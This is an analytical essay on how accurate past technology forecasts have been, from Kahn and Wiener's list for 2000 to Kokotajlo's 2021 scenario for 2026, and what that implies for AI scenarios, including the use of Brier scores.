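The best-known list is by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" before the end of the century and, separately, 25 that they thought less likely but important.

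After the deadline passed, Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists grade the hundred forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight judges independently rated each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant something that hadn't happened yet but still might. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the items met that standard.

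The four best-rated items included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts straight to homes. The four worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

The misses had different causes, and a scenario writer can be wrong to include an invention even if it is possible. Nobody knows how to make a person hibernate for months. Nuclear excavation was possible, since the United States had already blasted out a huge crater with a nuclear device in 1962, but the fallout was a good reason not to use it. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), an article on the economist John Kay's website, points out that automated grocery and department stores were also feasible, but people didn't want them.

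Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more than 45 successes. They described the items on the shorter list as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which Muehlhauser translates into probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was more than 83% likely, at least 83 of the hundred should have come true. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions tend to be right 70 to 80% of the time.

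Muehlhauser is not certain of this reading, because Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. He adds that no poll from the time shows how other experts judged the same items. Without one, it is hard to tell whether 45% is a poor result or a decent one on difficult questions. The 25 less likely items would be a closer comparison for nanotechnology or brain emulation, but Albright's panel graded only the 100 more likely ones.

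### Why computing did better

Albright sorted the items into nine fields, including health, materials, defence and aerospace. According to the abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967. Lower costs made further innovation cheaper and let more people contribute, which kept the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for other technologies with similarly lasting trends.

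It is hard to forecast technologies by extending trends, because trends stop. *The future is not what it used to be* argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far more change than came in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living, and too little only in electronics. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil looked at rising lifespans and predicted that within ten years they would be growing by more than a year every year, which didn't happen.

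Brain emulation and molecular nanotechnology are both candidates for AI scenarios, but brain emulation fits Albright's advice better. The cost of mapping neurons has fallen steeply, while atom-by-atom assembly has no comparable trend to extend. Cheaper maps alone won't produce an emulation, though.

### Weapons for 2020

A later study of military forecasts found a much higher score. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) searched for publications from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020. They chose a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army project, and an adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer.

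They extracted 81 statements from these, including one that armies would use a robotic ground vehicle as a scout. They left out anything too vague to grade. They also removed the caveats, so a statement that a technology might be available if research went well became a statement that it would be available by 2020.

Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts, with at least four assessing each statement. They counted a forecast as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested and qualified system, or if someone sold or used one, even experimentally. They gave partial credit to forecasts that were partly right. The average score was 0.76. The study came out in 2018, before the forecasts' deadline, so a few of the failures may still have come true in time.

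Forecasts about information technology again scored higher than those about physical technologies. The 38 statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Some forecasts in the second group contradict each other. Peters predicted an aerial gunship with an electromagnetic gun, while O'Hanlon expected no such guns on ground or air platforms, and a similar pair of forecasts disagrees about lasers. At most one forecast in each pair could be right. But these contradictions explain little of the gap, because even if all four forecasts had scored zero, removing them would raise the average for physical technologies only to about 0.72.

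The choice of measure makes a much bigger difference. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to promising areas where research was still active. But they cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the gap between the predicted and actual years was at most 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. Under this rule, a technology predicted in 1996 for 2020 would have to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success even if the technology arrived in 2005, but Fye and colleagues would count that as a failure.

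| Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better from the judges | about 45% |
| Military technology for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in use anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| The same military forecasts | Promising field with active research | 89% |
| Forecasts in Fye and colleagues' study, 11 or more years ahead | Arrived close to the predicted year | 14% |

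These figures cover only what forecasters wrote down. Kott and Perconti consider failing to predict a technology as serious as wrongly predicting one, but they didn't try to count the technologies their five sources missed. A forecaster who left out everything uncertain would therefore do very well in a study like theirs.

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Expertise in the particular subject made no difference to accuracy. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a problem for scenario writers, who have to predict both.

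### A 2021 forecast of 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote it one year at a time, much as he and his colleagues later wrote *AI 2027*. The 2021 scenario describes popular chatbots, a struggle between the United States and China over chips, and AI assistants that finally become useful in 2026.

"What 2026 Looks Like" contains very little technology outside AI. A chip shortage eases in 2024 because companies have built new factories, then returns in 2026 while they build many more. In its account of 2023, self-driving cars and drone delivery "don't seem to be happening anytime soon". It has no humanoid robots, nanotechnology, brain emulation or human intelligence enhancement. By 2026 in the scenario, AI has not made the world economy grow any faster.

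Kokotajlo was clearly right to leave out the most exotic technologies, since none of them has arrived. But he overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories, as he agreed when Collier (2026) went through his essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. She said that nearly all the new factories had been late and that the chip shortage had got worse.

Collier raised the common view that people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo called this a myth and said that, if anything, he had underestimated how widely people would use AI. That reply is weak, because millions of people can start using a chatbot without anyone spending years building a factory. His better point was that he had never predicted robots everywhere, so the mistake about factories was isolated.

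The forecast about self-driving cars is hard to grade. When Kokotajlo wrote, Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in part of the Phoenix area. It has since expanded to other American cities, but people still drive nearly all cars. He was right only if "happening" means replacing most drivers rather than running a working taxi service.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the essay as a whole, checking 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. It rated 19 totally correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 totally incorrect. (Its table gives the last two totals as 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The share rated totally correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

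Scott Alexander was more generous in *Introducing AI 2027*, where he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing some exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't come, which fits Wise's finding, since Kokotajlo was better at predicting chatbots than their effect on politics.

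Kokotajlo took exotic technology seriously, even though his scenario includes none. He later explained in a comment that he had stopped at 2026 because he found the next part difficult and confusing to write. In his unfinished draft, AI takes over in 2027, and he thought the story would probably have reached Dyson swarms in about 2028 or 2029. One reader put the chance of Dyson swarms within eight years at one in a million. Kokotajlo replied that the time needed depended on how fast nanobots could double, and that less than a year seemed plausible with mature technology.

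Nobody can yet grade the part of his forecast that involves speculative technology. The years that have passed all come before AI takes over most research, and leaving nanotechnology out of them was an easy choice.

### Famous forecasts and human researchers

People remember forecasts that turned out well. If 50 people each write a detailed forecast, and each has a 5% chance of doing very well by luck, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. Newspapers praised the accuracy of Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions about 2014, but Kott and Perconti know of no study that scored them.

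Kokotajlo can fairly ask anyone who belittles his essay to produce one of their own from 2021 that is equally detailed and more accurate. That would show whether he did better than his critics, but to find out how well people can make such forecasts in general, someone would have to collect many of them before the results are known.

Vague wording also gives graders a lot of freedom. Albright's judges disagreed most about items such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, which could describe many different developments. Kott and Perconti admit that their assessors often had to guess what a forecaster meant.

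Humans did the research in all of these cases, which is the most important limit on applying them to AI scenarios. A superintelligence might achieve in 2035 what Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000, so their failed predictions are weak evidence that an invention will stay out of reach. The gap between computing and other fields is more likely to persist because, as Amodei argues, AI can speed up thinking more easily than experiments and construction.

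### Leaving out, dating later or giving odds

An author who has to commit to one story has some reason to leave out any particular physical invention. In every field except computing, at most half of the items Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" arrived on time, and the technologies considered for AI scenarios are more speculative than most of those items. But this doesn't justify leaving out major inventions altogether.

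Collier remarked that people at almost any moment in history would have been right to predict that they wouldn't live through the Industrial Revolution. That prediction would have been right for thousands of years, then wrong about the period that most resembles what scenarios of transformative AI describe.

The case for dating physical inventions later is stronger. Of the 81 military forecasts, 15 scored below one half, and at least six of those concerned fields where research was still active, so they may have been early rather than simply wrong. Pushing every date back would be a mistake, though, because Kokotajlo expected chip factories too soon but expected AI to master Diplomacy three years later than it did.

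The evidence for giving probabilities is stronger. Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score. For each forecast, they take the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it, then average the squares. Lower scores are better. Since about 45 of Kahn and Wiener's hundred items came true, a forecaster who gave every item the same probability would have scored as follows:

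| Probability given to every item | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.45 × 1² + 0.55 × 0² | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.45 × 0.5² + 0.55 × 0.5² | 0.25 |

A forecaster who gave each of the hundred inventions even odds would have done much better than one who was almost certain of them all or one who ruled them all out, and those two would have done equally badly. Giving the computing items higher odds than the rest would have improved the forecast further.

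Forecasters writing about superintelligence can't simply reuse the odds that human researchers will develop a technology, and no past forecast shows how much to raise those odds if AI does the research. They could give separate odds for each case, as in cross-impact analysis, so that readers who doubt AI will speed up research would at least have a figure they can use.
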